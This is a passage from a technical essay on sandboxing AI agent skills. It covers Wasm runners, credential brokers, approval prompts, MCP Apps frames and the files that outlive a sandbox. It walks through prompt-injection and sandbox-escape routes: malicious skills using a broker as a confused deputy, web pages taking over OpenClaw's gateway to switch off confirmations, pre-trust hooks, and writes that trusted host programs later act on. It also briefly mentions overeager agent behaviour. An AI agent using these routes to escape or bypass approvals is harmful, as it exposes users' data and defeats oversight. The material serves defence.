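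### Putting the runtime in its own restricted process

The safest response to both compiler flaws and speculative leaks is to keep secrets out of the process that runs Wasm. The calendar skill could run like this:

1. The supervisor starts a small runner program that contains Wasmtime, with no inherited environment variables.
2. The runner loads the skill and opens a channel to the supervisor. It then applies Landlock and seccomp restrictions to itself.
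3. The runner calls the skill's `summarise` function.
4. When the skill calls `get-events`, the runner passes the request to the supervisor. The credential broker, in another process, adds the token.
5. The runner returns the summary to the supervisor and exits.

If the skill escapes from Wasm, it controls a process that holds the week's events and little else. To reach the user's keys, it would also need to exploit a flaw in the kernel or the broker. It could still send any message over the channel, so the supervisor has to check each request itself rather than rely on checks inside the runner.

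An outer sandbox also protects against some mistakes in host functions. Linux does not allow hard links between separately mounted folders, so a launcher that used bubblewrap to mount the settings and Reports separately would have blocked the attack on read-only files.

Wasm makes a default-deny seccomp filter practical because only the runtime makes system calls, and every skill uses the same runtime. The runtime's developers can work out the short list of calls it needs once and block the rest. A skill also can't attack the kernel directly unless it first escapes the runtime.

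Compilation needs its own protection because the compiler processes an untrusted file. Bytecode Alliance's *Lucet security overview*, written for an older Wasm compiler, recommended extra protection, citing a project that compiled each module in a minimal, single-use container. The container limits the damage if a module crashes or takes over the compiler. It doesn't help if the compiler silently produces faulty machine code, as Cranelift did, because the runner then executes that code.

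Microsoft's *Hyperlight Wasm* describes a version of the company's Hyperlight project that runs Wasmtime in a tiny virtual machine with no operating system or simulated devices, only a block of memory and a processor. An attacker who broke out of Wasm would still have to escape the virtual machine. At release, Hyperlight Wasm had no default versions of the WASI functions, so each developer had to write the host's side of them. That code runs outside the virtual machine, where an error like the one with hard links could still do damage.

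A separate process or virtual machine adds messages to check and software to maintain. Running Wasm in the main process may be reasonable for a tool that the harness's developers wrote, but the Wasmtime flaws of 2026 are a strong argument for running skills from a public registry in a separate process or virtual machine as a second boundary.

### Why most existing skills won't run

Compatibility is Wasm's main weakness as a sandbox for skills. A Rust program can compile directly to Wasm, but a Python script needs a complete interpreter compiled to Wasm, partly because Python programs can create and run new code as they go.

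Willison, who develops open-source data tools, tried this in June 2026 because plugins for those tools run with the application's full privileges. Pyodide, a version of Python for browsers, didn't support running inside an ordinary Python program, so Willison had coding agents build a Wasm version of MicroPython, a small Python interpreter meant mainly for microcontrollers. The file is 362 kilobytes and includes 78 lines of C code that let Python scripts call selected host functions. The interpreter can stay loaded between calls, so scripts can reuse variables from earlier calls.

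Willison argues that a serious bug in the C code would at worst make the Wasm program fail. The bug couldn't break the Wasm sandbox by itself, but it could let a script take over the interpreter and call any of its host functions with any input, so those functions must do their own checks. Willison also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out, and it had not succeeded by the time of writing. This is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because the Wasmtime developers found many flaws in a far more heavily tested program. Willison labels the package an alpha release and recommends it only to people willing to take a significant risk.

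The calendar script might run in MicroPython, since it only fetches events and formats text. A skill that analyses spreadsheets or edits PDFs probably wouldn't run there. MicroPython includes only a small part of Python's standard library, and many popular Python packages contain native libraries, which are compiled for a particular processor and operating system. Someone would have to recompile each native library for Wasm, along with its dependencies.

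Skills that start other programs are even harder to support because WASI has no standard function for launching one. A skill that calls Git or a video converter therefore fails, and shell scripts consist mostly of such calls. Most of the ClawHub skills that Xiong and Zhang could read seem to use shell commands and would probably need rewriting. A developer could add a host function that runs any command, but the skill would then regain most of the access that the sandbox had removed.

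Microsoft says the biggest barrier to adopting Wassette's approach is porting existing applications, and it is developing tools to make this easier. Its *Hyperlight Nanvix* (2026) instead adapts the sandbox to existing programs by adding support for POSIX, the standard interface that Unix programs expect, to Hyperlight's small virtual machines. According to the announcement, developers have traditionally had to choose two of hardware isolation, fast starts and broad compatibility.

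An agent could also rewrite the code. Monperrus's agent has no shell and no Python. When it needs to process a file, it writes a Rust program, compiles it to Wasm and runs it with access to one folder. In one test, it needed a library for reading JSON, a common data format. It downloaded one, read the source and rejected it, then chose another with no dependencies and completed the task. Libraries that run their own code during compilation, or that depend on many others, don't work in this setup.

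The compiler is a weak point because Rust source code can make it copy a file's contents into the finished program. If the compiler runs with the user's full permissions, a prompt injection could use it to put a private key inside the sandbox. So the compiler also needs to run where it can read only the project's files.

For most users, combining Wasm with other sandboxes seems more practical than converting everything to Wasm. New tools that mainly transform data or call one online service fit Wasm well, while skills that depend on a shell or native libraries need a container or virtual machine. IronClaw's 0.x versions supported Wasm for untrusted tools and Docker containers for larger jobs.

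## Letting a skill use a credential without seeing it

A sandbox can keep the calendar skill away from Ana's passwords, but the skill still needs her calendar token. Passing the token into the sandbox would expose it to a stranger's code. A credential broker lets the skill use the token without receiving it.

### Why ordinary ways of passing a key expose it

Programs usually get their keys from environment variables, configuration files or command-line arguments. All of these expose the key to other code in the same trust domain.

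A skill usually inherits the harness's environment variables, so it may have the calendar token even if it doesn't need the token. On Linux, other processes running under the same account can usually read these variables too.

A configuration file also stays on disk between runs. Early versions of NemoClaw kept keys as plain text in a file that only the owner's account could read, but other code running under that account could still read them. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* explains that newer versions move the keys into OpenShell's gateway and delete the file once every key has been transferred. If an upgrade stops halfway, the old file can remain until the user runs the setup again.

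Command-line arguments are often the most exposed, because the operating system includes them in its list of running programs, which any account can read on many systems. Referring to a variable instead of typing the key doesn't help, because the shell fills in the value before it starts the command. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes an option that avoids this. The user gives OpenShell's command-line tool only the variable's name, and the tool reads the value from its own environment.

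Many rented cloud machines can also expose keys through a metadata service, which gives temporary cloud credentials to any program that requests them from a fixed internal address. Clearing the environment and hiding the disk won't protect those credentials if the skill can reach the address. NVIDIA warns users not to add the address to a sandbox's network policy.

### One request through the broker

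Suppose the calendar skill wants Ana's events for the week of 7 December. It sends a GET request, the web's standard method for reading data, without a token. IronClaw (2026) documents most of the checks below for Wasm tools in version 0.24.0:

1. The broker identifies the skill from something the supervisor controls, such as the channel that carried the request. A name inside the request would prove nothing, because the skill could write any name there.
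2. The broker compares the host, path and method with the skill's allowlist. IronClaw requires encryption by default. It also resolves sequences such as ".." before it compares paths, and rejects addresses with an embedded user name, which can make an unapproved host look approved.
3. The broker checks that this skill may use the calendar token. IronClaw keeps a separate list of permitted secrets for each tool, so access to a host doesn't automatically include a key.
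4. The broker scans the request for secrets. It should do this before adding the token, or the scan could find the token and block a legitimate request.
5. The broker decrypts the token and adds it, usually in a header.
6. The broker opens an encrypted connection to the calendar service and sends the request. If the service redirects it to another address, the broker must not take the token there without repeating the checks.
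7. The broker scans the reply. If it finds a secret, IronClaw returns an error to the tool in place of the reply.
8. Otherwise, the skill receives the week's events.

A skill that sends requests through the broker also gains the broker's network access. From Ana's computer, the broker may be able to reach her router or a database that accepts local connections without a password. IronClaw's built-in web tool blocks private addresses and the cloud metadata service. It looks up each host name and checks the IP addresses it resolves to, because the owner of a domain can point the name at a machine inside Ana's network. It also rejects all redirects. IronClaw's client for MCP servers has none of these protections, on the assumption that only the user chooses the servers' addresses.

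To add the token, the broker must read and change the request, which is difficult when the traffic is encrypted. An ordinary web proxy forwards encrypted connections but cannot read them. Anthropic describes two solutions. The skill can call a custom tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request. Alternatively, the broker can decrypt the skill's traffic, add the token and encrypt it again.

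The second solution works with existing scripts, but the sandbox has to trust a certificate that the broker controls. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. For example, Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript outside a browser, has a standard function for web requests that ignores them by default. If the sandbox has no other route to the internet, these programs fail to connect.

### Where the plaintext key exists

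IronClaw, OpenShell and Cowork all keep the user's main credentials out of some sandboxes, but they differ in what the sandbox receives instead.

IronClaw's Wasm tools do not receive the key, because the host process adds it to the request. IronClaw stores each secret encrypted and decrypts it only after the allowlist check. The plaintext key exists in the host process while it prepares the request, and at the service that receives the request.

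Container jobs in IronClaw 0.24.0 are an exception. Their proxy can add keys to unencrypted web requests but deliberately leaves encrypted connections alone, so a job that needs a key for an encrypted service has to fetch the decrypted value from an internal service. The job identifies itself with a random token that works only for that job and gives access only to the secrets granted to it. IronClaw revokes this token when it removes the container, but that doesn't disable a credential that hostile code has already copied, such as Ana's calendar token. On Linux, the internal service also accepts connections from every network the machine is on, so only the job token protects the keys unless a firewall blocks the port. Later versions added a proxy meant to keep secrets away from sandboxed code.

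OpenShell is designed for programs that expect a key in an environment variable. It fills the variable with a placeholder, a meaningless string that the program puts into its request in place of the key. The supervisor gets the real key from the gateway, and its proxy replaces the placeholder with it just before forwarding the request. The gateway stores the keys permanently, and its command-line tool can list their names but can't read their values.

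OpenShell makes two checks before it replaces a placeholder with the real key. The network policy must allow the program to contact the destination, and the key's settings must cover the destination's host, port and path. Suppose a sandbox may contact both GitHub and a file-sharing site. If a skill sends the GitHub placeholder to the file-sharing site, the proxy rejects the request and logs it without recording the placeholder or the key.

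The second check is recent. NVIDIA's *Providers v2* still listed it as future work in May 2026, when the proxy could send the GitHub key to any host that the network policy allowed. An attacker who could read requests arriving at one of those hosts could have obtained the key, even though it was kept out of the sandbox. By September, OpenShell enforced the check whether or not users had turned on the newer provider system.

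Amazon's cloud services need a different method, because their clients use the secret key to calculate a signature over the request and don't send the key itself. OpenShell's proxy therefore signs each request again with the real key before forwarding it.

Cowork keeps Ana's login in the host's keychain and gives its virtual machine the limited session token described earlier. Hostile code there may be able to copy the token, but revoking the token also disables the copy. This approach is simple and works with ordinary programs, as long as the service can issue limited tokens.

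| Design | What the skill's sandbox holds | Where the user's real key exists in plaintext on the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| IronClaw, Wasm tool | No key | The host process, while it prepares the request |
| IronClaw 0.24.0, container job | The real key, if the job needs it for an encrypted service | The host process and the container |
| OpenShell | A placeholder | The gateway and the supervisor |
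| Cowork | A session token with reduced permissions | The host, when a program reads it from the keychain |

### What a scan for secrets can miss

IronClaw's scanner uses the Aho-Corasick algorithm, which searches a text for many patterns in one pass. Pattern scanning works best on keys with a distinctive format, such as the Amazon key identifiers that consist of AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. UnveilTech, which makes a scanner, explains in its blog post *38 secret patterns we hunt (and why we stopped there)* that its product looks for that format but ignores random 40-character strings, because too many harmless identifiers look the same. The company accepts that it therefore misses some secrets, including most API keys designed before 2020. False alarms are an even bigger problem for a broker, because each one can block a legitimate request.

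A broker can also search for the exact keys it stores, which avoids most false alarms. But a key no longer matches once a program writes it in another form. In Base64, a common way to write data using a limited set of characters, a key that starts with AKIA starts with QUtJ instead. A scanner can decode Base64 before it searches, but it may still miss many keys. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret* states that the company's detector for such keys does not have high recall. Encrypting a key or splitting it between two requests would also defeat a simple search.

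Scanning is therefore much better at catching accidents, such as the leftover debugging lines in the leakage study, than at stopping code written to steal secrets. With a broker, the scan of outgoing requests mainly looks for keys that the skill found elsewhere, perhaps in one of Ana's documents. It can't flag her appointments as private, because they don't look like keys.

The scan of replies protects against services that repeat the key they received, for example in an error message. OpenShell doesn't rewrite replies, so a repeated key could reach the skill, as it could with Airlock. The risk depends partly on where the key goes in the request, because services probably repeat web addresses and message text more often than login headers. OpenShell can replace placeholders with keys in headers and web addresses, but does so in message text only if the policy explicitly allows it.

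### Sending mail without the mail key

Suppose Ana also installs a skill that emails a weekly summary to her team. The skill can't read her mail key, but a malicious update could still make it send the summary to a stranger through the broker. The broker would then act as a confused deputy, adding the key to the request so that the mail service accepts the message as Ana's.

Such misuse is hard to find afterwards. Anthropic points out that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

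Permission to read mail can be more dangerous than permission to send it. A skill that can read Ana's inbox can use password-reset messages to take over accounts whose keys the broker never held.

The remedy is to limit what the skill can ask the broker to do. A shortened provider profile for the calendar skill, in OpenShell's format, could look like this:

```yaml
id: ana-calendar
credentials:
  - name: calendar_token
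    env_vars: [CALENDAR_TOKEN]
    refresh:
      strategy: oauth2_refresh_token
      scopes: [events.read]
      max_lifetime_seconds: 3600
endpoints:
  - host: calendar.example.com
    port: 443
    protocol: rest
    enforcement: enforce
    rules:
      - allow:
          method: GET
          path: /v1/calendars/work/events
          query:
            from:
              any: ["2026-12-07"]
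            to:
              any: ["2026-12-13"]
binaries: [/usr/bin/python3]
```

A scope is a limit that the calendar service itself attaches to the token and enforces. With the scope `events.read`, the service would refuse to create an event even if a bug in the broker let the request through. But scopes are usually broad, and this one might cover every calendar in Ana's account and every year of appointments.

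The rules under `endpoints` are narrower and allow the skill to read one calendar for one week. The supervisor would have to fill in the dates for each run from Ana's order, because a malicious skill would choose a longer period. Allowing only GET also stops the skill from sending data out through an invitation to a stranger, as described earlier.

Limiting a skill's HTTP methods works only if the service uses different methods for reading and changing data. Services that use GraphQL, a query language for online services, often accept both through the same method and address. For these services, OpenShell's rules can specify the type and name of a GraphQL operation.

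The last line of the profile is meant to identify the program making the request. OpenShell gets the program's path from the kernel and calculates a fingerprint of the file, so replacing the file during a run doesn't help an attacker. This works well for a compiled program, but a Python script is run by the Python interpreter, so OpenShell can't use the profile to distinguish between two Python skills in the same sandbox. OpenShell also checks the parent programs, but two skills started by the same harness would probably have the same ones. Giving each skill its own sandbox and its own providers solves the problem.

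Identity becomes harder to track when one tool calls another. If the calendar tool calls the mail tool to send a message, the broker receives a request from the mail tool. One solution is to give the request only the permissions that both tools have. The calendar tool has no permission to send mail, so the broker rejects the request. Ana would have to grant that permission explicitly if she wanted the two tools to work together.

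A short lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a stolen token. In the profile, the calendar token lasts at most an hour. OpenShell's gateway keeps a separate refresh token, which it uses to get new calendar tokens and never passes to the sandbox. For Amazon's cloud services, the gateway can likewise keep a long-lived key and create temporary ones from it.

Token expiry does little against a skill that misuses the broker without stealing the token, because the gateway keeps renewing the token. The supervisor has to end the skill's access by closing its channel when the run finishes, which may be after only a few seconds for the calendar skill.

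The agent could also have its own account. If Ana gave that account read-only access to one calendar, the calendar service would enforce the limit and record the agent's actions separately from hers. Anthropic has not settled whether agents should have their own identities or use the user's, and suggests the answer may be a mixture.

### An approved address is a set of permissions

Adding a service to an egress allowlist lets the skill use everything the service offers at that address, unless the broker also checks the requests.

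Anthropic learned this when someone outside the company reported the Cowork incident described earlier, in which files went to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy had checked only the destination, and the approved address accepted uploads to any account. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist as a "capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations.

The fix adds a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic's address and passes only those that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so requests with the attacker's key are rejected. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address, since data could also leak that way.

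Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other client's, so they can't detect that a key came from a planted file. But code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

The calendar broker should likewise reject any login details that the skill supplies. If it only adds its own token when none is present, a malicious skill could include an attacker's token and save Ana's events in the attacker's calendar. A broker that replaces placeholders also has to reject ordinary keys, not just unknown placeholders.

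Binding requests to Ana's account doesn't stop a skill from publishing her data through that account. OpenShell's built-in GitHub profile allows reading and writing through GitHub's API. If Ana's token had the necessary scopes, a malicious skill could put her private files in a public repository under her name, using only requests that send the right token to the right address.

A filter can also misidentify where traffic is going. By default, Anthropic's sandbox runtime checks the host name a program gives when it opens an encrypted connection, but doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. Many websites share the same servers, so a program can sometimes give an approved name and then request a different site inside the connection. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reported a filtering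 flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data leave through an approved server. Vercel did not yet have a fix at the time.

Anthropic's broader lesson from the failure of its own proxy is to be wary of custom components. It argues that widely used tools have survived far more attacks than anything a company writes for its own product.

The incident only partly supports this. Anthropic's proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad, and an older, well-tested proxy would have let the same files through under that rule. Established proxies such as Envoy can add keys and enforce allowlists, but someone still has to decide which requests to allow.

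A flaw in OpenShell is better evidence for Anthropic's point. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) describes an error in how OpenShell for Linux handled paths, which let requests bypass the path rules in its network policy. The flaw, rated 8.5 out of 10 for severity, could expose or alter data. It affected people who relied on those rules to allow access to only some parts of a service. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) urged users of OpenShell and NemoClaw to install the available updates. The calendar profile depends on the same kind of rule to limit the skill to one calendar, so it should have a narrow scope as well.

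### What an attacker can take without the key

Anthropic argues that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter, whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker. This is true of the key as long as code can't escape the sandbox, the broker sends the key only to the right service and the service doesn't send it back. OpenShell's missing check in May and IronClaw's container jobs show how a product can fail to meet those conditions.

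Even then, the argument applies only to the key. The calendar skill must receive Ana's events to summarise them, so a malicious version would have that week's appointments. It could put them in its output, hide them in the Reports folder or send them through any service the broker lets it use.

Keeping the key outside still greatly reduces the data the skill can get, from everything the token gives access to down to one week of events. The policy's limits set that amount, so they matter as much as the key's secrecy.

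Some services let a client create additional API keys and return them in the reply, where the skill could read a key that the broker never stored. A scan might recognise the new key, but it is safer to leave key creation out of the policy.

Other requests are harder to decide in advance. If the mail skill tries to send the summary to an address it has never used, a fixed rule can't determine whether Ana has a new colleague or a malicious update has changed the skill. The broker has to ask her, and her answer is only useful if the skill can't change what she sees or click the button for her.

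## Keeping the interface and approvals out of the skill's reach

When the mail skill tries to write to an unfamiliar address, the message goes out only if Ana approves it in the interface. The interface has a lot of power, even if it stores no passwords, because the harness treats whatever arrives through it as her wishes and she relies on it to know what she is approving. It also often holds a session token, a temporary key that proves to the agent that a command comes from a logged-in user.

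In OpenClaw, this token controls almost everything. The gateway is a background service on the user's computer that handles logins, chats, settings and the coordination of the agent (Paganini, *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, 2026). MITRE found that an attacker who controlled the gateway could switch off user confirmation and then run commands directly on the host. The attacker wouldn't have to trick Ana into approving anything, because the agent would no longer ask her.

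A skill could also interfere with the screen. On Linux desktops that use the older X11 display system, a program connected to the display can usually read what the user types in other windows and generate clicks. The calendar script doesn't need a display, so its launcher can withhold the connection. A harness that runs in a terminal also has to remove control sequences from a skill's output, which can erase lines or draw a fake prompt.

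### One approval, step by step

For the mail skill's message, a sound approval could work like this:

1. The skill sends its request to the supervisor. The policy requires a question for new recipients, so the supervisor stores a copy of the whole request where the skill can't change it.
2. The supervisor composes the question from that copy: which skill is sending, from which account, to whom and with what text. If the interface also shows the skill's own explanation, it labels the explanation as coming from the skill.
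3. The interface shows the question in a window that the skill can't draw on or cover. The button stays inactive for a moment, so a click that Ana meant for something else doesn't count.
4. Ana approves, and the interface returns her answer with the number of the stored request.
5. The supervisor checks that the approval is recent and unused, then passes the stored copy to the broker, which adds the mail key.

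The stored copy prevents the same kind of race that Sandlock avoids with network addresses. If the supervisor asked the skill for the message again after Ana's answer, the skill could supply a different recipient. The approval could take the form of a short record:

```
action:       send mail as ana@example.com
recipient:    j.moreno@example.net (new)
fingerprint:  SHA-256 of the stored request
skill:        weekly-mail 1.4.2, run 8813
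valid:        once, until 09:05
```

The fingerprint is a short value calculated from the request, and any change to the request changes it. If the interface, supervisor and broker are separate processes, they can use the fingerprint to check that they all have the same request. The last line stops the skill from reusing an old approval.

Shell commands are harder to approve this way because their effect depends on more than their text. A skill could get `python3 week.py` approved and then rewrite `week.py` before it runs, so the fingerprint has to cover the script as well. The program may also interpret a command differently from the check. *CVE-2026-28363 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes such a case in OpenClaw, where the agent could run certain commands without approval if they contained no dangerous options. For `sort`, the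 check recognised one dangerous option only when it was spelled in full, but the program also accepts abbreviations, so some commands that should have required approval ran without it. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.23.

### Figma's split between logic and display

Some extensions need to show the user more than a line of text. Figma, a design tool that runs in the browser, lets outside developers write plugins with their own windows. It displays these windows using iframes, which are web pages inside another page. Browsers separate pages by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port. If a frame and the page around it have different origins, they can't read each other's contents and can communicate only by sending messages.

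Figma's *How to build a plugin system on the web* describes how Figma first put each plugin entirely inside a frame. The plugin had to work on a copy of the user's document, and preparing the copy took 14 seconds for one very large Microsoft file. Figma then split plugins into two parts that exchange messages. The logic runs in a sandbox that can access the document directly but can't use the browser's functions. The display runs in a frame that can use those functions but can't access the document. LottieFiles' *How Plugins Work* describes the same division in an animation tool.

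The split keeps a plugin from altering Figma's own menus and dialogs, but it doesn't keep the document secret from the plugin's author, because the logic can send what it reads to the display, which may have network access. A similar window for the calendar skill would need network limits as strict as the runner's, or Ana's events could leave through it.

Figma originally ran plugin logic using the Realms shim, a library that ran plugin code in the same JavaScript engine as Figma's own code but hid the browser's functions from it. In September 2019, researchers found several ways to escape this sandbox. The library could fail to distinguish objects inside the sandbox from objects outside it, because both belonged to the same engine.

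According to Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019), the company stopped approving new plugins on the day of the first disclosure. Four days later it also blocked updates to existing plugins, because updates reached every user immediately. One week after that, it switched to QuickJS, a separate JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly. QuickJS represents objects so differently that this kind of confusion can't occur. The switch made some plugins slower. Figma audited the published plugins and found no sign that any had exploited the flaws.

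Figma could make the change quickly because it had built its plugin functions on a narrow layer that worked with either engine. The Realms version of that layer was about 500 lines long. Figma left open the possibility of going back to Realms, but this soon became unattractive. Agoric, which developed the Realms library, reported in *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security* that it had found more flaws while fixing the first ones, and it ended security updates.

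A better engine doesn't protect against mistakes in the functions it offers to plugins. PT Security's *Zero-click RCE in Figma Desktop* (2026) describes a later chain of flaws in Figma's plugin functions and desktop program that let an attacker run code with the program's privileges.

### Framed interfaces in MCP Apps

MCP Apps, an extension of the Model Context Protocol, standardizes framed interfaces for agents. An MCP server can supply a web page, such as a form or chart, which the user's chat program displays inside the conversation. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Cursor and VS Code among the products that follow the standard.

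The specification, by Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, has been stable since January 2026. It sets these rules for the chat program:

- The server declares its page in advance, so the chat program can inspect the page before any tool runs.
- The page runs in a sandboxed frame. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* explains that the frame has no access to the chat program's page, cookies or storage.
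- The frame can't connect to any outside domain unless the server has declared it. The chat program may allow fewer domains than the server declares, but never more.
- The frame sends its tool calls to the chat program as messages. The chat program must reject calls to tools that the server has reserved for the model, and it may ask the user to approve the rest.

If the chat program is a web page, it must place a second frame between itself and the server's page, and that frame must have a different origin from the chat program's. This middle frame may run scripts and keep its own origin. If it shared the chat program's origin, those two permissions together would let its code alter the chat program's page and remove the sandbox.

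These rules keep a hostile page away from the chat program's data, but the permitted messages still give the page some of the user's authority. One message type adds text to the conversation in the user's role. The chat program may ask for consent first, but the specification doesn't require it. A malicious page could post "send the summary to this address too", and the model would treat it as Ana's instruction. Another type adds information to the model's context, and the chat program doesn't have to show it to the user. For an untrusted skill, the chat program should label such text as coming from the skill and never count it as an approval.

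A third message type is a request for the chat program to open a link. Even a page without network access could leak private data by putting it in a web address that the user's browser then opens, so the chat program should show the full address and get the user's approval first. The domain rule has a similar weakness, because a malicious author can declare a server they control. Salomon and colleagues recommend warning users when a page needs outside domains, but the chat program can also refuse those domains.

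The frame could also imitate an approval window. The chat program can give pages its own colours and fonts so that they look consistent. A server can request a page without a visible border, and a page can ask to fill the whole window, though the chat program can refuse either request. Salomon and colleagues list misleading content as a remaining risk and advise marking the frame's edges clearly. That helps with a form inside the conversation, but less with a page that fills the window. It would be safer to show approvals in a separate area that no frame can cover, and to shrink any full-window page before asking for approval.

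### Web pages that reached OpenClaw's controls

OpenClaw's gateway normally listens on the loopback address, which a computer uses to connect to itself. This keeps other machines out, but the user's browser is on the same computer and runs code from every page the user visits. Browsers generally let a page open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to a local port. The browser includes the page's origin in the connection request, and the gateway has to check that origin.

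Three flaws in early 2026 let web pages exploit this. NVD's official records are *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), *CVE 2026 28458* (2026) and *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*. OpenClaw's advisory for the third, in PT Security's *PT-2026-25469 · Npm · Openclaw*, also describes the conditions for an attack.

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Who was exposed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 | The interface can trust a gateway address that it finds in a link | Users with a stored token who opened a malicious link or page | 2026.1.29 |
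| CVE-2026-28458 | A local connection to the browser relay needs no token | Users who had installed and enabled the relay's browser extension | 2026.2.1 |
| CVE-2026-32025, "ClawJacked" | Local login attempts need no limit | Users with a guessable gateway password who opened a malicious page | 2026.2.25 |

In the first case, the interface connected to the address in the link without asking and sent it the stored token. An attacker could use the token to change the sandbox and tool settings. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that listening only on loopback gave no protection, because the victim's own browser made the connection. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* found no confirmed widespread exploitation, but advised users who had visited untrusted sites with a vulnerable version to replace their tokens and other credentials.

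The browser relay flaw exposed the user's other accounts. A malicious page could run scripts in other tabs and steal the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites.

ClawJacked let a web page guess the gateway password without a rate limit, because the gateway limited failed logins only for remote connections. The gateway could also pair with a new local client without asking the user. A page that guessed the password could do anything a logged-in operator could.

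Other accounts of ClawJacked can mislead users about whether they are safe. OWASP lists it as CVE-2026-28363, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10, but that CVE number belongs to the `sort` flaw. ClawJacked appears to be CVE-2026-32025, which has an official score of 7.5. Its official description matches the attack, and GCVE (2026) credits it to a researcher at Oasis, the company that discovered ClawJacked. The official record and OpenClaw's advisory both give 2026.2.25 as the fixed version, while Paganini gives 2026.2.26. A user who looked up OWASP's CVE number could install version 2026.2.23 and remain vulnerable.

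OWASP recommends limiting login attempts even when they come from the same machine. Anthropic similarly advises developers to treat local listeners like requests from the internet.

A skill's script can be more dangerous here than a web page because it doesn't go through a browser, so it can claim any origin and origin checks don't stop it. The sandbox has to block the gateway's port, and the token must be stored where the script can't read it. The calendar skill's policies block the port by allowing a connection only to the broker.

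Dividing the token's powers would also help. If the token for chatting couldn't change the sandbox settings, an attacker who stole it could still give the agent orders but couldn't remove the sandbox's limits. Changing those limits could require the user's computer password, entered in an operating system window.

### Settings that took effect before the question

An approval prompt also fails if the dangerous action happens before the prompt appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In three of them, code ran before the user had agreed to anything.

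In the most direct case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it. The project's settings file defined a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read this file during startup, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder, and ran the hook. In the other cases, Claude Code also processed material from the folder before the developer decided to trust it.

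Anthropic fixed all three by ignoring the project's settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. The same rule makes sense for skills. A harness can show a new skill's name as plain text when it asks Ana whether to install it, but it shouldn't run the skill's setup script or load its settings until she agrees.

### What the approval figures show

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's usage data, people approved about 93% of these prompts. The company found that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each, and that this approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

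With a 93% approval rate, most prompts interrupted people without changing what happened, which makes it easy to get into the habit of clicking "allow". The rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless, because attentive users would have approved just as many if 93% of the requests were reasonable. The number of harmful requests users refuse matters more, but it can't be worked out from an overall approval rate.

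This matters for designs that leave the last decision to the user. In the IsolateGPT tests, 7.6% of attacks reached a permission request. If users approved those requests at the same 93% rate, about 7.1% of all attacks would succeed, so asking for permission would stop almost none of the attacks that got that far. Users might approve fewer, because IsolateGPT showed a warning with each request.

With the 84% reduction from Claude Code's sandbox, a developer who used to see 100 prompts would now see about 16. This figure mainly measures convenience, since a harness could eliminate every prompt by never asking. The reduction is safe only if the sandbox limits the damage from commands that now run without approval. Blocking the network by default provides much of that protection. The remaining prompts are more likely to involve actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, so they deserve more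 attention.

Experienced users let Claude Code proceed without individual approvals about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Relying on interruption can work during a long programming task, where a developer may notice the agent going in the wrong direction. It works badly for the mail skill, which can send a private summary before anyone has time to react. Anthropic also expects such drift to become harder to notice as agents write more complex commands and users run several agents at once.

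A model can also review the actions. Claude Code's auto mode approves safer actions automatically and catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours before they execute. The sandbox still has to limit the damage from those it misses.

For Ana's skills, fixed rules can cover routine work, such as reading this week's events and sending the summary to her team. The supervisor can then ask her only about rare actions she can judge. She can probably say whether she knows J. Moreno, but not whether a long shell command is safe. If she chooses "always allow", the permission should cover only that recipient and that version of the skill.

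## Files and local services that carry effects out of the sandbox

A sandbox limits a skill while it runs, but it doesn't control what other programs later do with the files the skill wrote. Suppose a skill may write to a project folder, and Ana's code editor loads a settings file from that folder when she opens the folder. If the settings can name a command to run, the skill can choose the command, and the editor will run it with Ana's full rights even though nothing in the sandbox has failed.

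*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the security company Pillar escaped the sandboxes of four coding agents, almost always because a trusted program outside the sandbox acted on something the agent could write. It concludes that an agent's blast radius includes every file the agent can write that the host later trusts.

Such effects can go unnoticed for a long time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, mostly through mistakes rather than attacks. Among the reports that showed whether and when the user noticed the harm, 10% of users noticed only later and 8% never did. The true shares are probably higher, because people rarely report harm they haven't noticed.

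### Auditing the boundary

An audit has to follow the skill's output to the programs that use it:

1. List everything the skill can write, including files that don't exist yet, printed output and log entries.
2. For each item, list the people and programs that read it. Include programs that start on their own, such as backup tools and editor extensions.
3. Note each reader's authority, and whether it displays the content, takes settings from it, runs it or passes it to a model.
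4. List the local services the skill can call, and what each will do for a caller.
5. Wherever a reader or service has more authority than the skill and acts on what it receives, remove the access, restrict the reader or add a check between them.

For the calendar skill, which can write anywhere in Reports and call the broker, the audit might look like this:

| Item | Who acts on it, and with what authority | What could go wrong | Remedy |
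|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | The agent, the next day, with its email tool | It follows an instruction planted in an event title | Read the summary in a context without that tool |
| A program or a document with macros | Ana opens it under her own account | Code runs outside the sandbox | Accept only one text file |
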